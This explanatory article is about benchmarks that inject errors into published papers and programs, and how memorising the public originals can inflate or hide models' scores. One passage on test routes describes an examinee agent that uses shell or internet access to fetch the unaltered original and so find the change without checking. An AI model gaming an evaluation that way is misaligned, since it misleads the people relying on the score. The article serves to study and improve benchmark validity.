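# How public availability and memorisation affect benchmarks built by injecting errors into existing work

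## Benchmarks with injected changes, and why a public original matters

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with recorded answers that people use to compare AI models with one another or with humans. One type of benchmark tests whether a language model or human reviewer can find mistakes in finished work. The builder takes an existing scientific paper, computer program or mathematical proof, introduces an error, and asks the model or reviewer to find it.

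The *artefact* is the work that the examinee sees, and the *original* is the artefact before the benchmark's builder changed it. An *injected change* is a deliberate alteration that makes the artefact wrong, in a place the builder has recorded. A *harmless edit* changes the wording or form but leaves the artefact correct. In a program, a harmless edit can be a *behaviour-preserving rewrite*, which changes names, order or form but not what the program does. *Locating* an injected change means pointing to the passage or line that contains it, rather than only saying that something is wrong.

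Published papers and open-source programs make convenient originals, but developers train language models on much the same material. A model may therefore have been trained on the correct version of a paper or program before it is tested on the altered one. A human reviewer who reads the journals may also have seen the original.

### Why builders inject errors

Collecting natural errors requires finding them first, which was a problem for McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) when they trained models at OpenAI to criticise code, as described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Many ordinary answers contain no severe bug, and a person rating a critique may miss the same bug that the critique missed. So they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as if they had caught it in code review. Raters who had these descriptions agreed with one another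 more than raters who didn't. Natural errors in papers are no easier to use, because withdrawal notes often don't state the exact error. This is one reason Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) inserted their own errors in *FLAWS*.

In a program, the builder can choose precisely where to inject an error. *RepoDebug* (2025) injects errors through the syntax tree, the parsed form of a program in which each call or condition is a node, so the builder can pick which node to break. Prose allows less precision, but the answer key can still be sound. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) injects defects into specifications of research ideas, and annotators judged that the recorded clarification resolved the defect in 98% of the synthetic items.

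Injection also lets benchmark builders control difficulty. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent break working machine-learning projects under a budget that set how many files and lines it must change. Other models then had to repair them. The best solve rate among 14 models fell from 95% on the easiest tier, with one bug per project, to 9% on the hardest, with around fifty. The method also needs few source projects. The team made 6,674 broken variants from 222 projects and checked each variant by running it.

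Studies disagree on whether injected changes are as hard to find as natural errors. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, gave twelve models 42 circuit designs written in Verilog, a language for describing digital hardware. Each design came once with a real bug from a code-writing model and once with a one-step mutation such as a flipped comparison. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 mutations. McAleese and colleagues, by contrast, report that human readers found inserted bugs harder to spot than natural ones. But their contractors were told to check that an AI critic missed each inserted bug at least some of the time, and somebody had already noticed every natural bug in the comparison. Differences in how the bugs were injected probably explain much of the disagreement.

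Better injection methods can make the errors realistic, but every item still has a correct version somewhere. If that original is public, it serves as an answer key, because a reader who has both versions can find the change by comparing them line by line, without knowing anything about the subject.

### A trial report with one wrong number

In a hypothetical example, a published report of a drug trial states that the investigators enrolled 240 patients, of whom 150 (62.5%) recovered, 66 (27.5%) did not, and 24 (10%) left the study. The benchmark's builder changes 240 to 260, records where the change is, and leaves the rest of the report unchanged.

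One examinee checks the arithmetic. It divides 150 by 260 and gets 57.7%, where the report has 62.5%. This mismatch alone doesn't locate the error, because the 150 or the percentage could be wrong. The examinee then calculates that 66 out of 260 is 25.4% and 24 out of 260 is 9.2%, so the three groups make up only 92.3% of the patients. The three counts add up to 240, and using 240 as the total makes all three percentages correct. A wrong sample size therefore explains all the discrepancies.

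Another examinee has read the original trial report, remembers that it gave 240 patients, and points to the 260 in the altered version. This is *comparison from memory*, which means finding the change by noticing that the artefact differs from the remembered original, without working out why the change is an error.

Both examinees answer that the sample size should be 240, so any scorer will mark both as correct. Asking for a reason is of limited help, because an examinee who remembers where the change was made can easily supply the arithmetic. It does catch cruder failures. When Mahmud had 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts audited, 94% named the real defect, but Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy circuits and correctly explained only 41%. A benchmark that didn't require an explanation would have credited that model with the full 74%.

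### What the score is evidence for

A benchmark score has *validity* if it measures what the benchmark's builder says it measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, use the fuller term construct validity, the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the target ability. They reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity.

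Benchmarks with injected changes are meant to measure how well a model finds errors in work that nobody has checked, such as a new manuscript sent to an editor or a programming team's new code. No corrected version of such work exists yet, so the model cannot find the errors by remembering one.

A little algebra shows the damage. Suppose an examinee remembers a share *m* of the originals well enough to spot every change in them, and finds the changes in the rest by checking, with success rate *c*. Its score is

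*m* + (1 − *m*)*c*.

With *m* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.3 the score is 0.65, yet on unchecked work of the same difficulty this examinee will find 30% of the errors. Nothing was wrong with any of the answers that earned the 0.65. What fails is the step from the score to the new manuscript. Rankings can fail as well: a model with *m* = 0 and *c* = 0.5 scores 0.5 and comes second, although it is the better reviewer of new work. (The assumption that memory always helps is generous. A familiar text can also lead a reader to overlook a change.)

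Good reviewers rely on knowledge, and only some of it spoils the measurement. A reviewer who doubts a 62.5% recovery rate because drugs of that class seldom do so well would have the same doubt about an unpublished trial, so a valid score should include that knowledge. Remembering this trial's sample size would not help in reviewing any other trial. The two kinds of knowledge overlap in practice, because a famous result becomes part of what a field knows, and Bean and colleagues concede that reasoning and existing knowledge are hard to separate in some tasks. They recommend testing the knowledge separately and adjusting the score. They had in mind models that lack a fact they need, but the same method also suits models that have memorised the original paper.

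### Three routes from the original to the examinee

A model may have seen the original in training, or a person may have read it before. Wu, He and colleagues explain in *BenchChecker* (2026) that developers of code models like to train on recent snapshots of public projects, and a snapshot taken after a bug was fixed contains the fix. For six benchmarks made from real bugs, they found over 85% of the source projects in The Stack v2, a large public collection of training code. In more than half of the benchmark items, the fix was still in place in the project.

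Training data can inflate benchmark scores even if it doesn't contain the benchmark itself. *Excess Separability* (2026) distinguishes verbatim test items, paraphrases of them, the source document without the questions, and later discussion of the benchmark, all of which can inflate scores to different degrees. In an ordinary quiz about a document, a model that has seen the document still has to work out the answers, but when a benchmark injects a change, the source document is the unaltered original and contains the answer.

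This weakens two common safeguards. The *training cutoff* is the date after which, by the developer's account, no material entered the model's main training data. A *held-out set* consists of items that the benchmark's builder keeps private or made after the tested models were trained. A private item made today from a paper published before the cutoff counts as held out, even though the original paper could have been in the training data.

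An examinee with a search engine or a network connection can also look up the original during the test. An agent that can download the published trial report, for example, does not need to remember it. Mahmud's models had no tools, so they could not look anything up. Wu, Qiang and colleagues gave their agents an unrestricted shell, in which an agent can run any command. They withheld the correct code, but for a public project this works only if the agent cannot reach the internet from the shell.

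The files that the builder supplies can also contain traces of the original. A file name may reveal the change, or a trial's registration number may lead to a public record with the planned sample size. Mahmud removed file names and revealing comments, and dropped items in which, for example, a comment marked the correct line. Some traces help only when combined with what a model has memorised. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from a task in Django, a public web framework. GPT-5.2's reasoning identified the code as a development version of release 4.1 and included, from memory, that a parameter named `edit_only` was introduced at about that time. The hidden tests required that parameter, although the task description did not explicitly ask for it.

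### From exposure to an effect on the score

None of these routes guarantees that a score will change, and people often confuse four things that do not always occur together. *Exposure* means that the original, or material about it, was in the model's training data, or that the reviewer read it earlier. *Memorisation* means that the model can reproduce or recognise specific content of the original. *Contamination* is overlap between benchmark material and training data that can alter scores. The *effect on the score* is the change that actually results.

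Models can forget text they saw in training, so exposure doesn't always lead to memorisation. According to the analysis in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), many large models, including Llama 3 405B, have forgotten the data from the beginning of their training, while examples that recur throughout training are remembered best. However, it isn't safe to assume that any particular item has been forgotten, because models in the *Hubble* (2025) experiments began to memorise test examples after as little as one copy.

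A model may also have memorised parts of the original without the detail that was changed. For example, it may be able to recite the trial's title and main finding from news coverage that never gave the number of patients. That knowledge cannot help it with the 260.

Even when the overlap bears on the answer, it may not change the score. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) trained BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled test items, and held other test items back. They measured memorisation by how much better the model filled in the labels of seen items than of unseen ones. They measured the effect on the score, which they called exploitation, as the gap in task performance between seen and unseen items after fine-tuning. With 100 copies of the test items in a large body of clean text, memorisation reached 15% and exploitation stayed below 1%. When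 the items came early in training, however, exploitation exceeded measured memorisation. The models were small and old, so the percentages will not transfer to current ones, but the second result means that a negative test for memorisation does not prove that the score is unaffected by contamination.

Evidence from ordinary benchmarks may also not carry over to benchmarks with injected errors. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), small models trained on up to 3,162 copies of a set of mathematics problems lost their whole advantage once the experimenters changed the wording or the numbers. An injected error also changes the memorised text, but memorisation can still help a model find it. A mathematics problem with new numbers has a new answer, so remembering the old answer doesn't help. In the trial report, the answer is the mismatch between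 the old number and the new one, which a model can spot if it remembers the old number.

Most builders will know SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from twelve public Python projects. A model reads a description of each bug and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found material faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. That figure describes test quality in a sample chosen for its failures, and isn't direct evidence about memorisation. To test for memorisation, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the human-written fix or exact details of the task for some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that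 advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too.

OpenAI's probe showed that models had memorised certain problems, but it did not measure how much this inflated the score. Wu, He and colleagues tried to measure the inflation by removing items whose fixes had probably been in the training data. The solve rates of the ten leading submissions on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than 20% in relative terms. The drop shrank from 40% for 2023 to 5% for 2025, which they take as a sign that newer models generalise better. Removing items also changes the mix of problems, so some of the drop may reflect a change in difficulty. The 5% figure also does not apply to injected changes, where a model need not write a working fix and remembering one number can be enough.

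## How knowing the original can reveal or hide the change

A language model splits a document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training raises the probability of the training text, and once the model has memorised a passage, it gives the original continuation a probability close to 1. If a benchmark's builder changes a word in that passage, the model gives the new word a very low probability, because nearly all the probability is on the original word.

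### What memorisation does to the probability of a number

Suppose a published trial report states that the investigators enrolled 412 patients, and the benchmark builder changes the number to 214. For simplicity, assume that 500 numbers are possible there and that each is a single token.

A model that has never seen the report gives each number a probability of 1/500, or 0.002. A model that has memorised the sentence gives 412 a probability of 0.9. The other 499 numbers share the remaining 0.1 equally, so 214 gets about 0.0002.

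The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities measures, in bits, how strongly the model favours the original. Each extra bit doubles the ratio.

- Without memory: log₂(0.002 / 0.002) = 0 bits.
- With memory: log₂(0.9 / 0.0002) = log₂(4,500) ≈ 12 bits.

Most of the 12-bit difference in surprise between the altered number, 214, and the original, 412, comes from the original becoming easier to predict. The surprise of a token is −log₂ of its probability. Memorisation raises it from 9.0 bits to 12.3 for 214 and lowers it from 9.0 bits to 0.2 for 412. The altered number is therefore only a little more surprising with memorisation than without it. It stands out because the model predicted the rest of the memorised passage almost perfectly.

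A model's preference for the original doesn't prove that it has seen the original before. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination. One of these papers uses a method that replaces words with synonyms and checks whether the model assigns the original a higher probability. The original may be more probable simply because the synonym is a rarer word, and a later test on the Pile, a public collection of training text, contradicted the method's assumption. Injected changes have a similar problem because correct text is often more predictable than incorrect text, so a model can favour the original without having memorised it.

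The signal also marks any difference from the original, whether or not it is an error. If the builder replaces "enrolled" with "recruited", a model that has memorised the sentence will assign "recruited" a low probability, even though the edit is harmless. An examinee that reports every such difference does well only if the artefact contains few harmless edits.

### Why a chat model may not report the change

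The 12 bits exist in the model's calculations while it reads. A chat model writes its review afterwards, without a list of the words to which it assigned low probability. Some trace of the surprise may carry over, since the model can draw on its earlier calculations as it writes, but it still has to turn that trace into a statement that something is wrong. *Excess Separability* notes that how far memorised material affects a model's answers also depends on how its developer fine-tuned it.

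A benchmark builder cannot infer from a model's probabilities what it will write. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) compared buggy lines of code with their corrected versions. Measured by the least probable token in each line, the models favoured the correction in 68–79% of pairs. Yet when the same models had to write the line themselves, they produced the buggy version more often. Part of this gap comes from the choice of measure, because measures that average over the whole line showed a much weaker preference for the correction.

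In explicit recall, the model writes something like "the published figure is 412". To do so, it must identify the report, retrieve the number and compare it with the text. GPT-5.2 did something similar when it connected a Django parameter with release 4.1. Explicit recall can still work after the text is reworded, because the model may know the number from abstracts or news coverage without having memorised the sentence. It can also be false, since models sometimes invent published figures. It helps whoever judges the score, because the answer shows where the correction came from.

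### Experiments on recognising the original wording

A model may recognise a text that it cannot recite. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) tested this with items from public datasets. GPT-4 made altered copies of each item, replacing some words with synonyms but keeping the meaning and sentence structure. Each question offered the original, three altered copies and the option "none of the provided options", and the model had to pick the exact original.

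Models tend to favour certain positions in a list, regardless of what is in them. The two researchers therefore first ran the quiz with four altered copies and no original, then put the original only in positions that the model had rarely chosen. On 100 items from AG News, a dataset of news articles, GPT-4 chose position A 29 times, "none" 71 times and position B never when the original was absent. It still never chose B when a new altered copy was put there, but it chose B 88 times when the original was there.

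They also ran the quiz on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 after deliberately exposing them to 1,000 items from each of two datasets that had appeared after the models' training cutoffs. The models picked the original 70–87% of the time when all the quiz items came from those 1,000, and 2–5% of the time when none did. An older method, which gave the models the beginning of each item and checked whether they could write the rest, detected at most 1% of the items in the same models. A builder who only asks a model to recite the original could therefore conclude that the model doesn't know it, even though the model would recognise it.

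In *DE-COP*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on books, with freer paraphrases. They asked models to pick out the original passage from among three paraphrases by Claude 2, and repeated each question in all 24 possible orders to cancel any preference for a position. On older books that were probably in the training data, ChatGPT picked the original 72% of the time and Claude 2.1 73%; guessing would give 25%. When asked to continue a passage from its first 32 tokens, ChatGPT came close to the real text in only 1% of attempts and Claude 2.1 in only 8%.

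The paraphrases of older books might have been easier to spot. To check, the team gave part of the quiz to ten people, who averaged 34%. Unlike the models, they did better on new books than on old ones, though some were not native speakers and older books are often written in more formal English. A smaller flaw is that Claude did somewhat better on its own paraphrases than on ChatGPT's, so it partly recognised its own style.

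Another of the team's tests is more relevant to benchmarks built from scientific papers. It covered 50 research articles, half from before 2022 and half from 2023. The team reported the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen older article gets a higher recognition score than a randomly chosen newer one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Claude 2.1 reached 0.91, Mixtral 0.74 and Llama 2 70B 0.73.

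All of these models are several generations old. A later study, *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025), applied the same test to GPT-4o with technical books from the publisher O'Reilly. The AUC was 0.82 for text behind the paywall but only 0.64 for the free samples. These figures are rough because they come from 24 books, but they suggest that a paywall is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen a text.

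*Copyright Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises DE-COP for taking about 590 seconds per book with Llama 2 70B and for using some questionable evaluation data. Fu and colleagues object to both quizzes' assumption that exposure always leads to verbatim memorisation. A model can also pick the original by luck, so the quizzes give better evidence about a whole dataset than about a single item.

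A high score on a memorisation quiz shows that a model remembers the original, but the model may not use that memory when it reviews an altered copy. The quiz shows the original next to altered copies and tells the model that one of them is genuine. In a benchmark with injected changes, a model reviewing a trial report sees only the number 214 and must notice, unprompted, that it used to be 412.

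### When the familiar version hides the change

Memory can also make an examinee miss the change, because it takes the altered text for the version it knows. The same memory can hide or reveal the change, depending on how carefully the examinee reads. Suppose 412 in a report has been changed to 214, and the examinee's memory favours 412 by a factor of 4,500, or about 12 bits. If it reads carelessly, what it takes in from the page might favour 214 by a factor of only 100, or 6.6 bits. By Bayes' rule, the odds are then 45 to 1 that the page has 412, so the examinee finds nothing wrong. If it reads carefully enough to favour 214 by a factor of a million, or 20 bits, it correctly reads 214, and the conflict with its memory reveals the change. An examinee with no memory of the report would read 214 correctly in both cases, but would have to find the error by checking.

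People who proofread familiar text can miss a change because they read the version they remember. Experiments with altered images and puzzles suggest that models also fall back on the familiar version, so a language model may miss a changed number even though it receives the number as exact text.

The effect is most striking in images. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asked five models to count the legs in pictures of common animals with one leg added, so that birds had three and mammals five. The models were right 2.12% of the time, and 94.14% of their wrong answers gave the animal's usual number of legs. On birds, every model except GPT-4.1 scored zero. This pattern fits reliance on memory, but a model that failed to see the extra leg would also give the usual number, and the extra leg may be easy to miss on a bird because its legs are thin.

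Poor vision can't explain errors on text puzzles. In *Phantom Recall* (2025), the best of 11 language models solved the original puzzles almost perfectly but did much worse on altered versions. Many of the models' wrong answers were solutions to the original puzzle. Prompting the models to reason in a structured way reduced the gap but did not close it.

*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar fall in scores, often of more than 50%, on problems with subtly changed conditions. The experimenters considered whether the models had detected the changed condition but treated it as a typo and answered the problem they assumed was meant. A "Forced Correct" prompt, designed to rule this out, raised scores on the changed problems only somewhat and generally lowered scores on the originals. Silent correction would matter a great deal in an error-finding benchmark, because a model that reads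 214, assumes the writer meant 412 and carries on has detected the change but gets no credit unless it reports it.

Knowing a type of text can mislead a model even if it has never seen the particular item. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on genuine riddles and on riddle-like questions with a plain literal answer. The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the plain questions, where they looked for a trick in 49.7% of cases. Models that could recite more of the riddles nearly word for word were also more accurate on genuine riddles (a rank correlation of 0.88), but with nine models, that could also mean that stronger models are better at both reciting and solving riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly switched to a literal reading when it should have, while each of the others kept looking for tricks in more than a third of the plain questions. The weakness may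 therefore be shrinking in newer models.

Models may score lower on altered items for reasons other than memorisation. The alteration may make an item harder, which is why *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) also moved altered puzzles into new settings with the same logic and answer. Models are also generally sensitive to wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found many cases where a model failed on a question's original wording but succeeded on a paraphrase, the opposite of what memorisation predicts.

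These experiments also differ from error-finding in that the models had to answer the altered item, not look for a mistake in it. An examinee that knows it is looking for an error may read more carefully. But a paper contains hundreds of numbers and claims, and the examinee may give each of them less attention than it would give the one changed condition in a short puzzle. The experiments show that memory can hide a change, but not how often this would happen in papers or programs.

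### What the model saw, and what that predicts for the score

The earlier formula, *m* + (1 − *m*)*c*, assumed that an examinee finds every change in the share *m* of originals that it remembers. If it finds changes in those originals at a rate *r* instead, its score is

*mr* + (1 − *m*)*c*,

which differs from *c* by *m*(*r* − *c*). Here *c* stands for what the examinee would achieve by checking alone, on items of the same difficulty. In the earlier example, with *m* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.3, the score falls from 0.65 to 0.20 if the familiar version usually hides the change and *r* is 0.1. If memory reveals some changes and hides others so that *r* comes out at 0.3, the score is 0.30 and looks unaffected, even though memory decided the result on many items.

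Whether *r* is above or below *c* depends largely on which version the model saw. The table shows this for the trial report, again with invented probabilities.

| What the model saw | How strongly it favours 412 over 214 | Predicted effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | None. The score reflects checking and general knowledge |
| The correct original | +12 bits | Higher if the model notices the mismatch, lower if it reads 412 into the text |
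| Only a public version with the flaw | −12 bits | Lower, because the wrong number looks familiar |
| The released benchmark item with its answer | Either way | Higher, because the model can repeat the answer |

A version with the flaw can become public in several ways. The builder may publish the altered artefacts without the answers, and a model developer may then collect them as training data. In software, a buggy version often remains in copies of a project after the original is fixed. The original may also contain an unnoticed error, which the model has then memorised as the normal text.

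Al-Kaswan and colleagues separated these situations for code using 16,899 pairs of one-statement bugs and their corrections from public Java projects. They searched for both versions of each pair in The Stack v2, which supplied most or all of the code that their models trained on. They found neither version for 67% of the pairs, and found the correction, with or without the bug, for about 27%. Public availability therefore did not usually mean exposure for this dataset. Exposure was more common in the benchmarks that Wu, He and colleagues examined, so a benchmark builder has to check the particular dataset.

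The next table shows how often one of the models, StarCoder2-7B, favoured the correction. The geometric mean combines the probabilities of all the tokens in a line and adjusts for the line's length. The last column shows how often the correction was the longer version.

| Found in the training data | Pairs | Correction favoured, by least probable token | Correction favoured, by geometric mean | Correction longer |
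|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 | 76% | 57% | 54% |
| Only the correction | 2,335 | 68% | 62% | 59% |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 78% | 44% | 48% |
| Both versions | 2,169 | 73% | 51% | 53% |

The geometric mean behaves as the invented example predicts. The model favours the correction most often when it saw only the correction, favours the bug when it saw only the bug, and is almost evenly split when it saw both. But exposure can't be the whole explanation, because the last column shifts in the same direction and exposure cannot change the length of a piece of code. The groups therefore contain different kinds of bugs. The results for the least probable token shift in the opposite direction. The team did not assign exposure at random, and bugs found without their correction had survived longer before repair, for an average of 14,152 commits (recorded changes to the project),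 against 6,373 for pairs where only the correction was found.

The results for wrong numbers are the closest to the trial report. By the geometric mean, another model, Mellum-4B, favoured the correct number in 87 of 118 pairs when only the correction was in the training data, but in 56 of 158 when only the bug was. When the bug was a wrong operator, all the models favoured the correction whichever version they had seen. If this holds for error-finding, exposure to a flawed version will damage items with altered numbers more than items with altered operators.

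The team also gave the models the preceding code and had them write the missing line five times for each pair. The models reproduced the buggy line more often than the correction in all four groups, and most often when only the bug was in the training data. Having the correction in the training data helped only slightly, and hardly at all for one model, SmolLM3. These results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in current chat models, because writing a line is a different task from reviewing one and the largest of these models has 15 billion parameters.

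Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited the CLEVER benchmark with much stronger models. CLEVER contains 161 programming problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The model reads a description of a function, writes a formal specification of what the function must do, and then has to prove that its specification is equivalent to a reference written by a person. The researchers ran systems based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on all the problems and judged 80 of the reference specifications faulty. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted all the findings.

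The references had been public since early 2025, so the models could have seen them in training. The auditors argue that this would have led them to find fewer faults, because a model that had memorised a faulty reference would write the same faulty specification, prove the two equivalent and report no problem. Instead, the Claude-based system's combined runs matched the reference on only 65 of the 161 problems, and its objections typically came with a counterexample that anyone could check.

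The auditors also tested GPT-5.1 on 16 problems. Its stated cutoff of September 2024 precedes CLEVER's release, so it could hardly have memorised the references. It flagged 7 of the 9 faulty references and none of the other 7.

The argument is convincing for the faults that the audit found, but weaker for those it may have missed, because the audit would not have caught a faulty reference that every system reproduced from memory. In three cases a system wrote a specification with the same bug as the reference, although it could have reached the same misreading independently. The effect of memorisation on the score also depends on what earns credit. CLEVER gives credit for matching the reference, so remembering a faulty one would raise a model's score while making the model worse at finding the fault.

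A model that has seen the released benchmark item with its answer may not need to read the artefact closely, because it can recognise the item and repeat that the number of patients is wrong. Ordinary benchmarks give some idea of the size of this effect. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, classed 13.8% as contaminated, and estimated the gain at 3 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the category. Six models lost 7 points on average when the questions referred to their subject indirectly, and almost 20 in law and in ethics, though some of that loss may reflect sensitivity to wording.

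Averages like these depend on how many items have leaked. If the builder of a small benchmark has published every altered artefact with its answer, the share of exposed items could be far higher than 13.8%. Using a new original for each item would not help if the builder released the new items in the same way, because the next generation of models could learn those answers too.

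## Choosing an original: public, recent, obscure or unpublished

Before injecting any errors, a benchmark builder can limit the effect of memorisation by choosing an original that the tested models are unlikely to have seen. Originals can come from five sources: well-known public work, little-known public work, work published after the models' training cutoffs, unpublished work whose owners give permission, and work written for the benchmark.

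The original also has to be correct, because an examinee gets no credit for reporting a genuine mistake that the builder overlooked. This requirement conflicts with the wish for an unfamiliar text. A famous paper has had thousands of readers who could have reported a mistake, but they have also spread its contents across the internet. An examinee can't have memorised a manuscript that nobody has read, but nobody has corrected that manuscript either. The entries in the table are rough judgements and depend heavily on the field.

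| Source of the original | Exposure risk | Cost | Realism | Confidence that the original was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known public work | High, often with many copies and summaries | Low | High | Fairly high for papers, lower for large programs |
| Little-known public work | Uncertain, with fewer copies | Low | High | Lower, because fewer people have checked it |
| Work published after the cutoff | Low at first, rising with each new model | Moderate, because the builder must keep replacing it | High | Moderate: perhaps peer review, but little scrutiny since |
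| Unpublished work, with permission | Low if it has never been online | High | Highest, since this is what reviewers receive | Low unless the builder pays for checking |
| Work written for the benchmark | Low for specific details, higher for textbook material | Highest per item | Often lower, because the pieces are short | High if it is small enough to test or prove |

### Public papers and programs

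Most benchmark builders use public work, which is free and plentiful. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten open-access psychology papers, and the best single system found 71. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) covers 74 papers in eight subject areas, from econometrics to genomics. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports 177 injected errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers, and three of the stronger systems found 57–73% of the subtlest errors.

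In Litvak's results, seven errors escaped every system, and all seven were omissions of information from the paper. A reader with the original at hand would notice a missing detail about as easily as an altered one, but a reader who has only the edited text has nothing on the page to check. This is a small hint that no system remembered the original well enough to notice those seven omissions.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) argues that an online search cannot lead a system directly to the errors in its contradiction benchmark, because they were invented for it. This is true, but a search can still find the unaltered paper. *Beyond Imitation* concedes that the benchmark is "not entirely resistant to adversarial exploitation".

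One compromise is to choose public work that is little known, which a model is less likely to have memorised. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) wanted to give a model that designs safety tests a real codebase it would not easily recall. They chose pgspot, a well-maintained tool that checks database scripts for security problems, which had 147 stars (bookmarks from users) on GitHub. Stars measure popularity, though, and even an unpopular project can be copied into a training set. Obscurity helps mainly because there are fewer copies and less discussion of the work, and models remember repeated material best. But the *Hubble* experiments found some memorisation after a single copy, so a builder who relies on obscurity should test whether the model knows the particular original.

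For programs, the bigger worry is whether the original is correct. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 20 actively developed public projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and searched the next 18 months of changes for fixes to bugs that were already there. They found 2,457, an average of 123 per project, and estimated that the total would reach between 7,200 and 9,400 within ten years. A manual check rejected 12 out of 100, so the true count is probably a little lower, but that still leaves about a hundred bugs per project on average before a benchmark builder injects any.

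When ten models searched the same projects, most of their reports matched none of the recorded bugs, but a panel of four of those models judged 84% of a sample of the unmatched reports to be real bugs. The researchers graded some of the sample themselves without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 93% of the reports where both reached a conclusion. A benchmark that treated every unrecorded finding as a false alarm would therefore mostly penalise correct answers. Builders can reduce the problem by asking about a single file or function whose behaviour they have tested thoroughly, though this makes the task less realistic.

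Papers have the same weakness on a smaller scale. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* includes a manual audit of 40 injected errors to confirm that they were genuine. Such an audit doesn't establish that the rest of each altered paper is correct.

### FLAWS: recent papers as a defence

FLAWS (Xi and colleagues, November 2025) uses recent papers to keep memorisation from affecting the scores. The team wanted peer-reviewed papers that were too new to be in the tested models' training data and had LaTeX source (the typesetting code behind the PDF) available for editing. They took papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and kept the 623 that first appeared on the preprint server arXiv after January 2025.

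Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 separately injected errors into these papers. Each model first listed a paper's main claims, then altered one or more passages for each claim so that the claim no longer held. The models were told to introduce a conceptual flaw that fitted the surrounding text and that a reader could detect from the paper alone. The filters removed most of the resulting errors.

| Errors remaining after each step | Injected by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Injected by GPT 5 |
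|---|---|---|
| Generation | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Removing invalid errors | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Removing errors that the injecting model judged too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Removing errors whose original passage could not be matched to the source | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Removing errors that the injecting model found when it searched for them | 1,560 | 632 |
| Removing papers that no longer compiled into a PDF | 1,287 | 468 |

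When a paper had several errors left, the team picked one at random. That left 448 papers with an error from Gemini and 265 with one from GPT 5, so the benchmark has 713 items. At least 90 papers must appear twice, with a different error each time. In a manual check of 59 errors from each model, 53 of Gemini's and 57 of GPT 5's were valid.

Five models then read the PDFs. Each could return up to ten passages, ranked by importance, and got credit if any of them matched a passage affected by the error. GPT 5 did best, scoring 39.1% when all ten passages counted and 9.0% when only the first counted.

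| Model | Stated training cutoff | Errors found, ten guesses | Errors found, three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | September 2024 | 39.1% | 19.2% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | July 2024 | 35.2% | 16.3% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | 23.4% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | March 2025 | 21.5% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 19.8% | 15.7% |

The two models with the latest cutoffs came last. If exposure had inflated the scores, one would expect the opposite. But the models differ in many other ways. GPT 5 and DeepSeek typically returned nine passages and Gemini only four, and the gaps are much smaller with three guesses. Comparing FLAWS with the higher scores on Litvak's older papers does not help either. Exposure may explain part of that difference, but the errors and systems also differ.

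### How well the FLAWS defence holds

Four of the five stated cutoffs fall before the first paper was posted. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose cutoff is March 2025, so its training data could include papers from February and March. Xi and colleagues first used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which has a November 2024 cutoff, but replaced it because it often failed to detect any errors. They acknowledge the possible leak and point out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed poorly anyway.

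Poor performance doesn't rule out exposure. As an invented example, suppose that Claude remembered a fifth of the papers and found 60% of the changes in those, but only 12% of the changes in the rest, where it had to rely on checking. It would then score 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 21.6%, almost exactly its actual result, and more than half of its correct answers would have come from memory. Nothing in the results suggests that Claude did remember a fifth of the papers. Familiarity may also have lowered its score by making changes harder to notice.

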